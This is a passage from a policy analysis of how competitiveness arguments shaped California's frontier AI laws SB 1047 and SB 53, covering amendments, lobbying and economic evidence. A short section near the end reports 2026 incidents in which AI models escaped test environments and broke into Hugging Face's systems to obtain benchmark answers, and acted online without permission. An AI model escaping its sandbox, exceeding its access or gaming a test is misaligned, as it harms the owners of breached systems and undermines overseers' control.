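On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three scholars would help the state develop "workable guardrails" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to produce the empirical analysis that he had found missing from the bill. He also promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

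Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), Olle called it "ironic" to give the work to outspoken critics of safety rules. Li replied that it would be ironic to write such rules without the experts building AI. She was right that the group needed people who understood the technology, but Olle's criticism was also fair, because Newsom had named no equally prominent supporter of SB 1047 to lead the group alongside her.

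Newsom also expanded the state's work on catastrophic risks. He signed SB 896, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that cause mass casualties. The office was already studying risks to energy infrastructure with frontier AI companies, and he told it to examine water systems in the coming year and communications soon after. These measures did not require developers to test models or publish safety plans, so the largest companies were still bound only by their voluntary promises.

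Wiener's second bill drew on the experts' recommendations, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), and this time Newsom signed.

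## How competitiveness concerns shaped SB 53

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill than the one Newsom signed. In March 2025 it only protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on training a model and created a group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Wiener added the main duties on developers in July, after Newsom's experts had published their report. In September he cut back several of those duties, partly in negotiations with the governor's staff. Most of the September cuts favoured the industry, but legislators rarely recorded whether the aim was to keep companies in California.

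### What Newsom's experts recommended

Newsom had asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes for the empirical analysis he found missing from SB 1047. They released a draft report in March 2025, took comments and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) did not endorse any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish more about their safety practices and outsiders would be able to check what they published. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, one of the contributors, had signed the open letter asking for a veto of SB 1047, and Li had been that bill's best-known academic critic. Their involvement suggests that the recommendations were made with the industry's worries in mind.

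The group expected disclosure to do little harm to innovation. Its main historical example was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid the evidence. AI developers also know more about their products than anyone else, and the group argued that sharing this knowledge would help the government oversee them "without stifling innovation".

The group's advice on thresholds complicated the case for exempting start-ups. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using a developer's size to decide whether the law applies, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and possibly risky model. A revenue test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. They preferred a threshold based on computing power, but mainly as a simple first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look, and they wanted the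 state to be able to change both what the thresholds measure and where they are set.

They also thought transparency was not enough, because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Independent evaluators would bring more people and more varied expertise, and would have no commercial ties to the developer. Commenters on the draft had replied that there were few qualified evaluators, and that these had no agreed standards and often no access to the models.

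Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes the irony that the recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed. The major exception was legal liability, which the group did not seriously discuss.

### From March to September

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no timely opposition to the early version of SB 53 before its April hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

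On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced the expansion of SB 53. His office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new duties drew on the experts' recommendations and would turn the largest developers' voluntary promises into law. Companies would have to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' report "perhaps gave the green light" for the expansion.

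A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with Wiener on more amendments. Some made the bill stricter, most importantly by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Another limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By August, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025), maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 for the mildest violations to $10 million for the most serious.

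Then the bill shrank. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) shows that the version of 2 September had already raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and Transformer reports that legislators removed the audit duty in the same round of amendments. They amended the bill again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists several ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns":

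- Legislators deleted the audit duty.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will only recommend changes to the legislature.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead.
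- Several kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

The September changes reduced the duties of some developers but added duties for others. For example, two developers might each have trained a model above the computing threshold, one with $50 million in annual revenue and the other with $300 million. The July version would have required the larger company to publish a full safety protocol and pay for audits from 2030, but would not have required the smaller one to publish anything. Under the final version, both have to publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents.

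The penalties also changed unevenly. The final bill caps the fine for any violation at $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This lowered the cap by 90% for the worst violations and raised it a hundredfold for the mildest. The July amendments had given developers 30 days to correct the mildest violations before they could be fined, and trade groups complained that the final bill gave companies no right to correct a violation first.

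The Assembly passed this version by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan. No senator had voted against the bill in May, but eight voted against this version, most likely because they were voting on real duties for developers for the first time.

### Matching the changes to the complaints

In the table, a link between a complaint and a change is documented if someone involved in the bill gave the complaint as the reason for the change, in writing or at a hearing. It is inferred if the change fits an earlier complaint but nobody recorded the reason.

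| Feature of SB 53 | Complaint about SB 1047 | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on release and no new liability for harm | Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Inferred; neither was in the early bill |
| No duty to be able to shut a model down | Nobody can switch off copies of an open-weight model | Documented in July |
| Heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold | The rules would burden start-ups | Documented for the first $100 million threshold; partly for the rise to $500 million |
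| Disclosure instead of prescribed safety measures | Developers had no standardized tests | Documented as following the experts' report; link to the complaint inferred |
| Attorney General cannot change the definitions | Regulators would have too much discretion | Documented; trade groups repeated the complaint in July |
| No audits | Audits could turn state guidance into binding rules | Documented as a concession to opponents; the exact reason is inferred |
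| Federal rules may replace some state duties | Washington should regulate frontier AI | Inferred from timing |
| CalCompute | Universities and start-ups lack computing power | Documented, but SB 1047 had it too |

The revenue threshold is the best-documented link to competitiveness. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the threshold would avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups", and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own transparency proposal. The committee presented the threshold as a response to the experts' doubts about computing power. But legislators, who were following the experts' report, chose to protect start-ups despite its advice against judging developers by their size.

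The committee recognised that a developer cannot shut down an open-weight model after releasing it. The July version therefore asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down the copies they controlled, and the final bill does not mention shutdowns. These changes responded directly to the fear of a "kill switch" that Li and others had raised in 2024, although the final text of SB 1047 had already addressed most of that concern.

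The removal of the audit requirement is harder to explain. The committee had argued strongly for audits in July, comparing developers without auditors to students who grade their own exams. It set the start date at 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to grow, which answered the main practical objection. The trade groups' letters don't explain the removal either, because the July letter addressed a version that did not yet require audits and the September letter addressed one that no longer did. At the hearing on 11 September, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Wiener also said he had worked intensively with the administration. Newsom's staff therefore helped shape the final package,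 but nobody said which cuts they had asked for.

The federal provision lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. It seems to have entered the bill in September, a few weeks after OpenAI asked Newsom for something similar but broader. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic and many of the bill's other supporters also preferred federal rules, so the clause may have had several sources.

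The trade groups' July letter, which the committee reprinted, shows the industry's influence better than any single amendment does. The California Chamber of Commerce and its partners asked legislators to limit the Attorney General's discretion, remove contractors from the whistleblower rules, let companies use their existing model cards as transparency reports, exclude publicly available information, and protect honest mistakes from the ban on false statements. The September version of the bill made all of these changes. The groups did not get a 60-day period to correct violations, an exemption for models that other people had substantially modified, or an end to the revenue test. Most of the requests concerned confidentiality, legal risk and paperwork, which affect how attractive a state is to companies, but the letter contained no threat that anyone would leave.

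### CalCompute

CalCompute was the part of SB 53 that most directly promised to help the industry. Wiener called it an industrial strategy and said it would give start-ups and academic researchers free or cheap computing power. At the September hearing, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that Stanford had only 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She also pointed to New York's Empire AI, a similar cluster that more than 200 researchers were already using. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, called CalCompute the one piece of Wiener's work that everyone should agree on.

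SB 53 creates a consortium to plan the cluster but does not build it. The consortium's 14 members, drawn from universities, labour groups, public-interest groups and the technology field, must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported an estimate of $2.5 million for the planning, and could not say what it would cost the University of California to run the cluster afterwards. Transformer called the idea uncontroversial but probably unfeasible.

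CalCompute, if California builds it, would partly address Li's complaint that universities cannot afford serious AI research. It would not replace the open-weight models she feared losing, because even a generous public cluster is unlikely to match the computing power that the largest companies use to train them. CalCompute gives start-ups a reason to like the law. The frontier developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53 already have their own computing power, so CalCompute is a weak reason for them to stay in the state.

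### What opponents predicted in 2025

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made almost the same relocation claim as the year before. In a letter reprinted in July, it argued that vague definitions "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". It did not name a company that might leave or estimate the cost of complying. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had by then replaced with 10^26 operations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprinted the letter on 12 September, after legislators had dropped the audits and cut the penalties. Nothing suggests that the association revised its forecast after these changes, which is a reason to give the forecast little weight.

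The California Chamber of Commerce had changed its argument much more. In 2024 it promoted a study predicting that substantial parts of the industry would close or leave. In September 2025 the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his amendments and said they would oppose the bill unless he made more. In their letter included in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they warned of "innovation chilled" if developers had to answer for models that others had modified, but did not predict that companies would leave.

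Their first objection was that the bill covered too few companies. Citing the experts' report and DeepSeek, they argued that small developers could also create dangerous models and that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's revenue. This was consistent with their position on SB 1047. But the obvious remedy would be to regulate more start-ups, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about competition within the industry than about the burden on innovation. A large developer that has to publish its safety plans has good reason to want its smaller rivals to do the same, and in July the same groups had warned legislators not to grant "competitive advantages" to some companies over others.

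The Chamber still made the broader argument about competitiveness. CalChamber's *Vague, Broad Definitions Plague Bills to Regulate AI* (2025), published on 4 September, warned that pending bills threatened California's ability to win "the global AI race" and the tens of billions of dollars in tax revenue it could bring. It attacked SB 7, on automated decisions about workers, and AB 1064, on children and chatbots, but did not mention SB 53. Neither of the bills it attacked was aimed at frontier models, but the Chamber probably saw them as a greater threat than SB 53.

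At the September hearing, the trade groups' witnesses spoke for less than a minute each and mostly referred to their letters. Diane Dixon, a legislator, asked the sharpest questions, including how the committee could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that the bill was "very light touch" and let companies redact their trade secrets. When Joe Patterson asked about companies outside the state, Wiener repeated his argument from 2024 that the law applies to anyone doing business in California. Dixon also asked why the large AI companies had taken no position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them.

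The companies were silent about the bill in public, but Transformer reports that they complained, mostly in Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. That same summer, Meta set up a political fund for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Both funds aimed to discourage AI regulation.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz struck a friendlier tone after Newsom signed SB 53. Meta, which had predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would deter innovation in the state, called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the law had some "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups, which Times of San Diego (2025) interpreted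 as a reference to CalCompute. His firm had earlier warned that SB 1047 would push companies out and help China. Companies risk little by being polite about a law that has already passed, but both could easily have repeated their old predictions and chose not to.

Those predictions continued to appear mainly in news reports that did not name who made them. StateScoop's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI bill* (2025) mentions critics who feared that mandatory compliance could push AI development out of the state, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a worry about slowing innovation during a race with China.

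The industry's forecasts may have changed because companies had sincerely objected to SB 1047's liability provisions and its ban on some releases. SB 53 had neither, so they had less reason to predict an exodus. It is equally plausible that lobbyists expected to lose and saved their strongest language for other bills. The companies that had made the most alarming predictions in 2024 did not apply them to SB 53 when it became law.

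### The signing

Newsom described SB 53 as proof that California could protect the public while its AI industry "continues to thrive". In the signing announcement, the governor's office cited the state's share of leading AI companies, job postings and venture funding. It also said that three of the four companies ever valued at more than $3 trillion (Google, Apple and Nvidia) were Californian and had created hundreds of thousands of jobs.

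These figures show how much the state had to lose, but not that the law struck the right balance. Most describe 2024 or earlier, and SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. At most, they suggest that California's existing taxes and regulations had not prevented the industry from growing there. Newsom had also cited the count of 32 leading companies in his message vetoing SB 1047, so it is equally consistent with vetoing that bill and signing SB 53.

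In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom wrote that the state's position in technology gave it an opportunity to offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". In 2024 he had treated the industry's strength mainly as something a bad law might damage. Now he also saw it as a source of influence, because other governments might copy rules that the leading companies already followed. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in the announcement that the law moved California towards the principles in their report, and that policy should keep "America at the forefront of technology". Their endorsement was careful, since the law has no equivalent of the independent checks they had recommended.

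### Did the concessions weaken the law?

Some critics thought the industry had won far too many concessions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that lobbying had weakened the law and that California had traded away safety and liability provisions. Transformer argued that dropping audits left a system with more "trust" than "verify", in which the state would rarely learn that a company had broken a promise unless an employee reported it.

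The details support much of this criticism. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the audit duty had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. It also noted that contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost their whistleblower protection, so the people best placed to notice a false safety claim may now have less protection for reporting it. The maximum penalty is a tenth of what New York's legislature approved that year for a first violation in its own frontier AI bill.

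It is less certain that competitiveness claims led to these concessions. Legislators recorded that they were responding to opponents, but the opponents' letters on SB 53 dealt mostly with secrecy, definitions and fines. The threat that companies would leave may have had more influence in private meetings or through Newsom, who had said in 2024 that he wanted to maintain the state's dominance. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, suggested a simpler motive, saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Both explanations could be true, but neither accounts for particular amendments.

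Whether the concessions were worth making depends on what Newsom would have done without them. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the White House, put the chance that Newsom would sign at about 75%. If Newsom would have vetoed the July version, as he had SB 1047, the cuts gained California a public record of safety plans and incidents. If he would have signed it anyway, the state gave up audits and larger fines for nothing. His staff's role in the final negotiations makes it more likely that the cuts as a whole were needed to avoid a veto, though not that each one was.

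The concession on audits may also prove temporary. A year later, Newsom signed SB 813 and asked for recommendations on outside audits. The bill creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom acted after the attacks by escaped AI agents, so his later support does not show that he thought audits were harmless in 2025. The audits that legislators deleted from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030 in any case.

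## The argument that safety rules help the AI industry

Most supporters of the two bills argued that safety rules would do the industry little harm, but some argued that the rules would help it. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reports that Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Anthropic's main reason for backing the bill was about competition.

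### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) wrote that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said the bill would create a "level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", so no large developer could gain an advantage by telling the public less than its rivals did.

The company expected the law to be a small burden because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. It approved of the exemptions for smaller companies. It would have preferred a federal law but thought AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

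Anthropic announced its support three days after the last amendments had weakened the bill, so the endorsement shows that one frontier developer was comfortable with a mild law. But Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, similar to one that legislators had just taken away from the Attorney General.

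The weak point in Anthropic's case is that it wrote that developers could face growing pressure to cut back but named no company that had done so.

### A common minimum for every developer

Bengio (2024) made the same argument for SB 1047 in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, and Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated it for SB 53 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. The argument holds only if a careful developer loses business to a careless one and all developers would earn more if all of them were careful.

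Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a year when both are careless about safety. Being careful costs a firm $10 million. If only one firm is careful, the other launches sooner and takes $15 million of the careful firm's profit. But each careful firm raises both firms' profits, because the public becomes more willing to use AI or a disaster becomes less likely. The table shows each firm's profit, in millions of dollars, for three sizes of that shared benefit.

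| Benefit to each firm from every careful firm | Both careless | Only one careful | Both careful | Effect of a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 each | Careful firm 77, rival 117 | 94 each | Both lose 6 |
| 8 | 100 each | Careful firm 83, rival 123 | 106 each | Both gain 6 |
| 30 | 100 each | Careful firm 105, rival 145 | 150 each | None; both are careful anyway |

Anthropic's argument applies when the benefit is $8 million. Each firm then earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn $100 million each. They would earn $106 million each if both were careful, and a law could require that. If the benefit were $2 million, the same law would cost both firms money, and if it were $30 million, both would be careful without a law.

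At these costs, a common rule raises both firms' profits if the benefit is between $5 million and $25 million. The lower limit is half the cost of care, because each firm benefits from its rival's care as well as its own. The upper limit is the cost of care plus the business a careful firm loses. The rule must also cover the firms' important rivals. With an $8 million benefit, each firm gains $6 million from the rule, and that gain would disappear if a developer outside the law took more than $6 million from each firm.

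Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI, but economists have shown that such cases are possible. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), a review of research on environmental regulation, describes a model by André and colleagues in which a minimum quality standard benefits every competing firm.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt its product. In their model, suitable safety standards for both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. A weak standard for the specialists alone can make the product less safe, because the developer leaves the safety work to them. That result counts against the use-based rules Newsom seemed to want in 2024. The paper supports Anthropic's position only indirectly,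 because the companies in the model are business partners rather than rivals.

SB 53 sets a low minimum standard for safety, because each large developer decides what its own safety framework promises and may weaken it later. Companies can therefore still compete by promising less. The law does more to equalize what companies disclose than what they spend on safety.

### Trust and demand

Bengio also expected SB 1047 to strengthen public confidence in AI, as he and three other professors had told Newsom. In Wiener's 2025 release, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media said that the country can win the AI race only if Americans "know and trust" that AI is safe. In a letter posted by Fathom (2025), academics who supported SB 813, then a proposal for voluntary safety certification, hoped for "widespread adoption based on trust and legal and regulatory clarity." All of them assumed that customers notice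 safety practices and buy more as a result.

The best recent evidence on consumers gives this argument limited support. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who ranked both products, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

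Trust in Claude came mostly from using it. About 76% of its users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with only 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Among non-users, the figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini, probably because the brands are so familiar. A published safety framework would have to build trust mainly through reputation, and few customers are likely to read one.

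People will pay for some protections. Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which 610 people stated, with real money at stake, what they would pay for a label revealing data-security problems in AI systems. The results suggested that verified disclosure need not disadvantage a company. But both studies concern privacy, which affects the buyer personally, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. The experiment's label was also perfectly reliable, whereas SB 53 does not require an audit of what companies publish.

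Another of Zou's results supports the case for a law. On each major platform, 35% to 37% of users said they trusted AI in general. Because the share hardly varies across platforms, this trust may depend on the whole industry's conduct, in which case a single careful company could do little to raise it.

Business customers have moved towards Anthropic, though probably for reasons other than safety. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 44% of the companies surveyed used Anthropic's models in production, up 25% since May 2025. OpenAI's share was 78%. Andreessen Horowitz did not attribute Anthropic's growth to safety, and a simpler explanation is that its models are good at programming. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main choice for a third of coding tasks.

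### Whether insurers reward safety

Insurers have more reason than consumers to read safety documents, because they pay when something goes wrong. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argued that insurance could reward careful AI companies the way fire insurance once rewarded safer building in Philadelphia. All three work for or advise the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance.

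Some insurers already examine a customer's AI systems before granting cover, according to the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Beazley asks customers about their AI governance before covering them and that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. None of these examples involves a discount for publishing a safety framework.

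Most insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while claims in court already run into billions. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes standard technology policies that are priced on revenue, staff numbers and past claims, without assessing the AI itself.

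CSIS blames this mainly on missing information. Insurers cannot see how a customer uses AI or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Many businesses will avoid a technology they cannot insure, which is a good argument that accepted standards and independent checks would help the industry. SB 53 provides little of the missing information because it deals with catastrophic risks at a few developers, while insurers also have to price everyday errors and lawsuits at thousands of companies that use AI. The independent verifiers that California recognised in 2026 under SB 813 are closer to what CSIS recommends.

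Better information might still not lead insurers to improve safety. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurance, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to make their customers more secure.

### Becoming the standard that others copy

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other governments. The head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said in Wiener's release that such guardrails "supercharge" innovation and set a model for the nation. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says California's rules have effects abroad because so many leading AI companies are there. Its summary of SB 53 gives an outdated maximum penalty of $10 million, from an earlier draft.

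Other states have since passed similar laws, so the prediction that others would copy California was at least partly right. But copying helps companies only if the later rules are similar enough that one set of documents satisfies them all. Europe's rules already differ. Wiener's office noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers to give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish less detailed plans. A developer active in both places therefore has to prepare both.

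It is also unclear why Californian companies in particular would gain. If the law applies to every developer doing business in the state, as Wiener maintained, a developer in Texas or London with Californian customers gets the same early practice as one in San Francisco. Developers that already do what the standard requires, such as Anthropic, would gain the most, wherever they are based.

### Preventing a disaster

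Anthropic wrote that the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". On this view, a mild law now protects companies against the harsh one that would follow a catastrophe. The argument holds only if the law makes a catastrophe less likely and the consequences of a catastrophe would fall on careful companies too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race to develop AI and only the one that finishes ahead can suffer for its unsafe choices. If real disasters worked like that, a careful company could ignore what its rivals did.

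The possible losses from an AI catastrophe are large enough to justify considerable costs. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's estimate that one could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and trillions if insurers, customers and investors then withdrew. AIUC has an interest in high estimates. But if a catastrophe would cost the industry $1 trillion, a law that lowered the yearly chance of one by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million a year. No one knows whether SB 53 reduces the risk by that much.

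Events in 2026 support the prediction of a harsher response. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to a benchmark. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. CSIS also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. Newsom responded in September by returning to ideas he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The proposals that followed also covered companies whose models had not escaped.

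But SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then and had not prevented the incidents. That is only modest evidence against the law, because none of the incidents caused serious harm and a disclosure law can reduce risk only indirectly. CSIS also presents new insurance exclusions for AI agents as a reaction to the summer's events. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, confirmed on 10 July that it was working on the exclusions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack six days later, so the attack probably did not cause them.

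### What environmental rules did to companies

Most economic research on whether regulation can help the companies it regulates has been about environmental policy. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules often improve a company's position against its rivals. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment* (1995), Porter and Claas van der Linde rejected the assumption that firms have already found the cheapest way to operate. Pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to reduce it may find savings.

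This idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, has three versions. The weak version holds that well-designed rules lead to innovation. The strong version adds that this innovation often more than covers the cost of compliance. According to the narrow version, flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology.

There is fairly good evidence that environmental regulation encourages innovation. Ambec and colleagues cite a study by Jaffe and Palmer in which a 1% rise in the cost of controlling pollution was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending, but not with more patents overall. Several later studies found an increase in environmental patents. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), which combined 58 papers, found a positive effect on green innovation.

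In a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, Lanoie and colleagues found that regulation led to innovation, which improved business performance, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the rules. The benefits may take several years to appear. In 17 Quebec industries, stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss.

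*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for states, regions or countries than for firms or industries. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) concluded that the benefits of innovation do not outweigh the costs of regulation for regulated companies, but that the harm to trade, jobs and plant location was small compared with general trends in production.

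This research gives little support to opponents' claim that safety rules would drive AI companies out of California in large numbers, or to supporters' claim that the rules would benefit companies enough to cover the cost of complying.

The weak version of Porter's hypothesis offers the most plausible parallel for AI. Bengio predicted that SB 1047 would encourage research on AI safety, which is a claim about innovation, not profit. SB 53 has the flexibility Porter wanted, since companies design their own frameworks. But he also wanted strict rules, and a law that requires developers to describe what they already do puts little pressure on them to innovate. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the materials a factory can save by reducing waste.

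The closest precedent for SB 53 is probably the Toxics Release Inventory, an American programme that makes companies publish their toxic emissions. Ambec and colleagues report that, on average, companies lost market value on the day the first figures appeared. Those whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions most, and later reductions raised the value of companies' intangible assets. Disclosure can change behaviour when investors pay attention. But emissions figures are far easier for investors to compare than safety frameworks, which each developer writes in its own terms.

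### Would companies do it without a law?

If safety practices are profitable, companies should adopt them without a law. The Cato Institute's *Do Environmental Regulations Increase Economic Efficiency?* compares the savings that Porter expected to "$10 bills" that executives have failed to pick up. In *Tightening Environmental Standards*, Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) accepted that such savings exist but called them minuscule next to the cost of pollution control. By their figures, in The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the savings were less than $2 billion.

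Ambec and colleagues describe several reasons why a company might pass up profits. Managers may put off an investment that costs money now and brings returns later, or exaggerate the cost of new technology to their superiors. These explanations don't fit frontier AI very well, because the leading developers adopted safety policies before any law required them.

One objection is that companies have reason to adopt safety measures without a law if those measures benefit them. This is a strong objection to the claim that safety rules build trust, at least where a company's own disclosures win it customers. Anthropic published its safety policy without a law requiring it, and received whatever goodwill followed. The objection is much weaker against the case for a common minimum standard. When the benefits of safety go to the whole industry, no company can keep them for itself, so each may rationally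 choose not to spend money on precautions.

### Do incumbents gain?

A company may also support a rule because the rule hurts its competitors more. In the earlier example, with a shared benefit of $8 million, care might cost one firm $4 million, because it already does most of the work, and its rival $20 million. A common rule would then raise the first firm's profit from $100 million to $112 million and lower its rival's to $96 million. The first firm would support the rule and could sincerely say it was good for safety. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025.

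Some environmental rules have favoured established firms. American air pollution rules in the 1970s were stricter for new sources than for old ones, and Ambec and colleagues cite evidence that power companies used older equipment as a result. SB 53 does the opposite, because its heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies. So although Anthropic has been accused of wanting to burden start-ups, it is more plausible that the company wanted to burden other large developers whose safety practices were weaker.

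Start-ups could still suffer later if the rules became stricter, since Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update them. A stricter law would be hardest on companies that had just crossed the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion.

Rules on the businesses that adapt AI models may give large developers a bigger advantage. In an economic model by Laufer and colleagues, regulating only those businesses often leaves the general-purpose developer better off, because the developer can take more of their revenue. A developer that wanted to use the law against smaller firms would have had more reason to support that kind of rule than to support SB 53.

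The other large developers' behaviour also counts against the charge that SB 53 mainly protected incumbents, who should have welcomed such a bill. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named among the bill's supporters in September 2025, and OpenAI did not ask for stronger rules until 2026.

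## The argument against a patchwork of state laws

In August 2025, while the legislature was still revising SB 53, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter signed by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules once it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have met both conditions from the first day. It had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code, and it had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate its models' capabilities relevant to national security.

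The proposal would have removed much of what SB 53 added. A developer would have complied by signing, whether or not it kept its promises. The public might have learned very little, because European rules let developers give their safety plans privately to a regulator, and developers can cooperate with CAISI on testing without publishing the results.

OpenAI (2025) put the argument more sharply in a summary the next day. It warned that a patchwork of differing state laws, all of which a national company must obey at once, "could slow innovation without improving safety". Its main historical example was the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. But that is one strict law in one state, so it has little to do with a patchwork.

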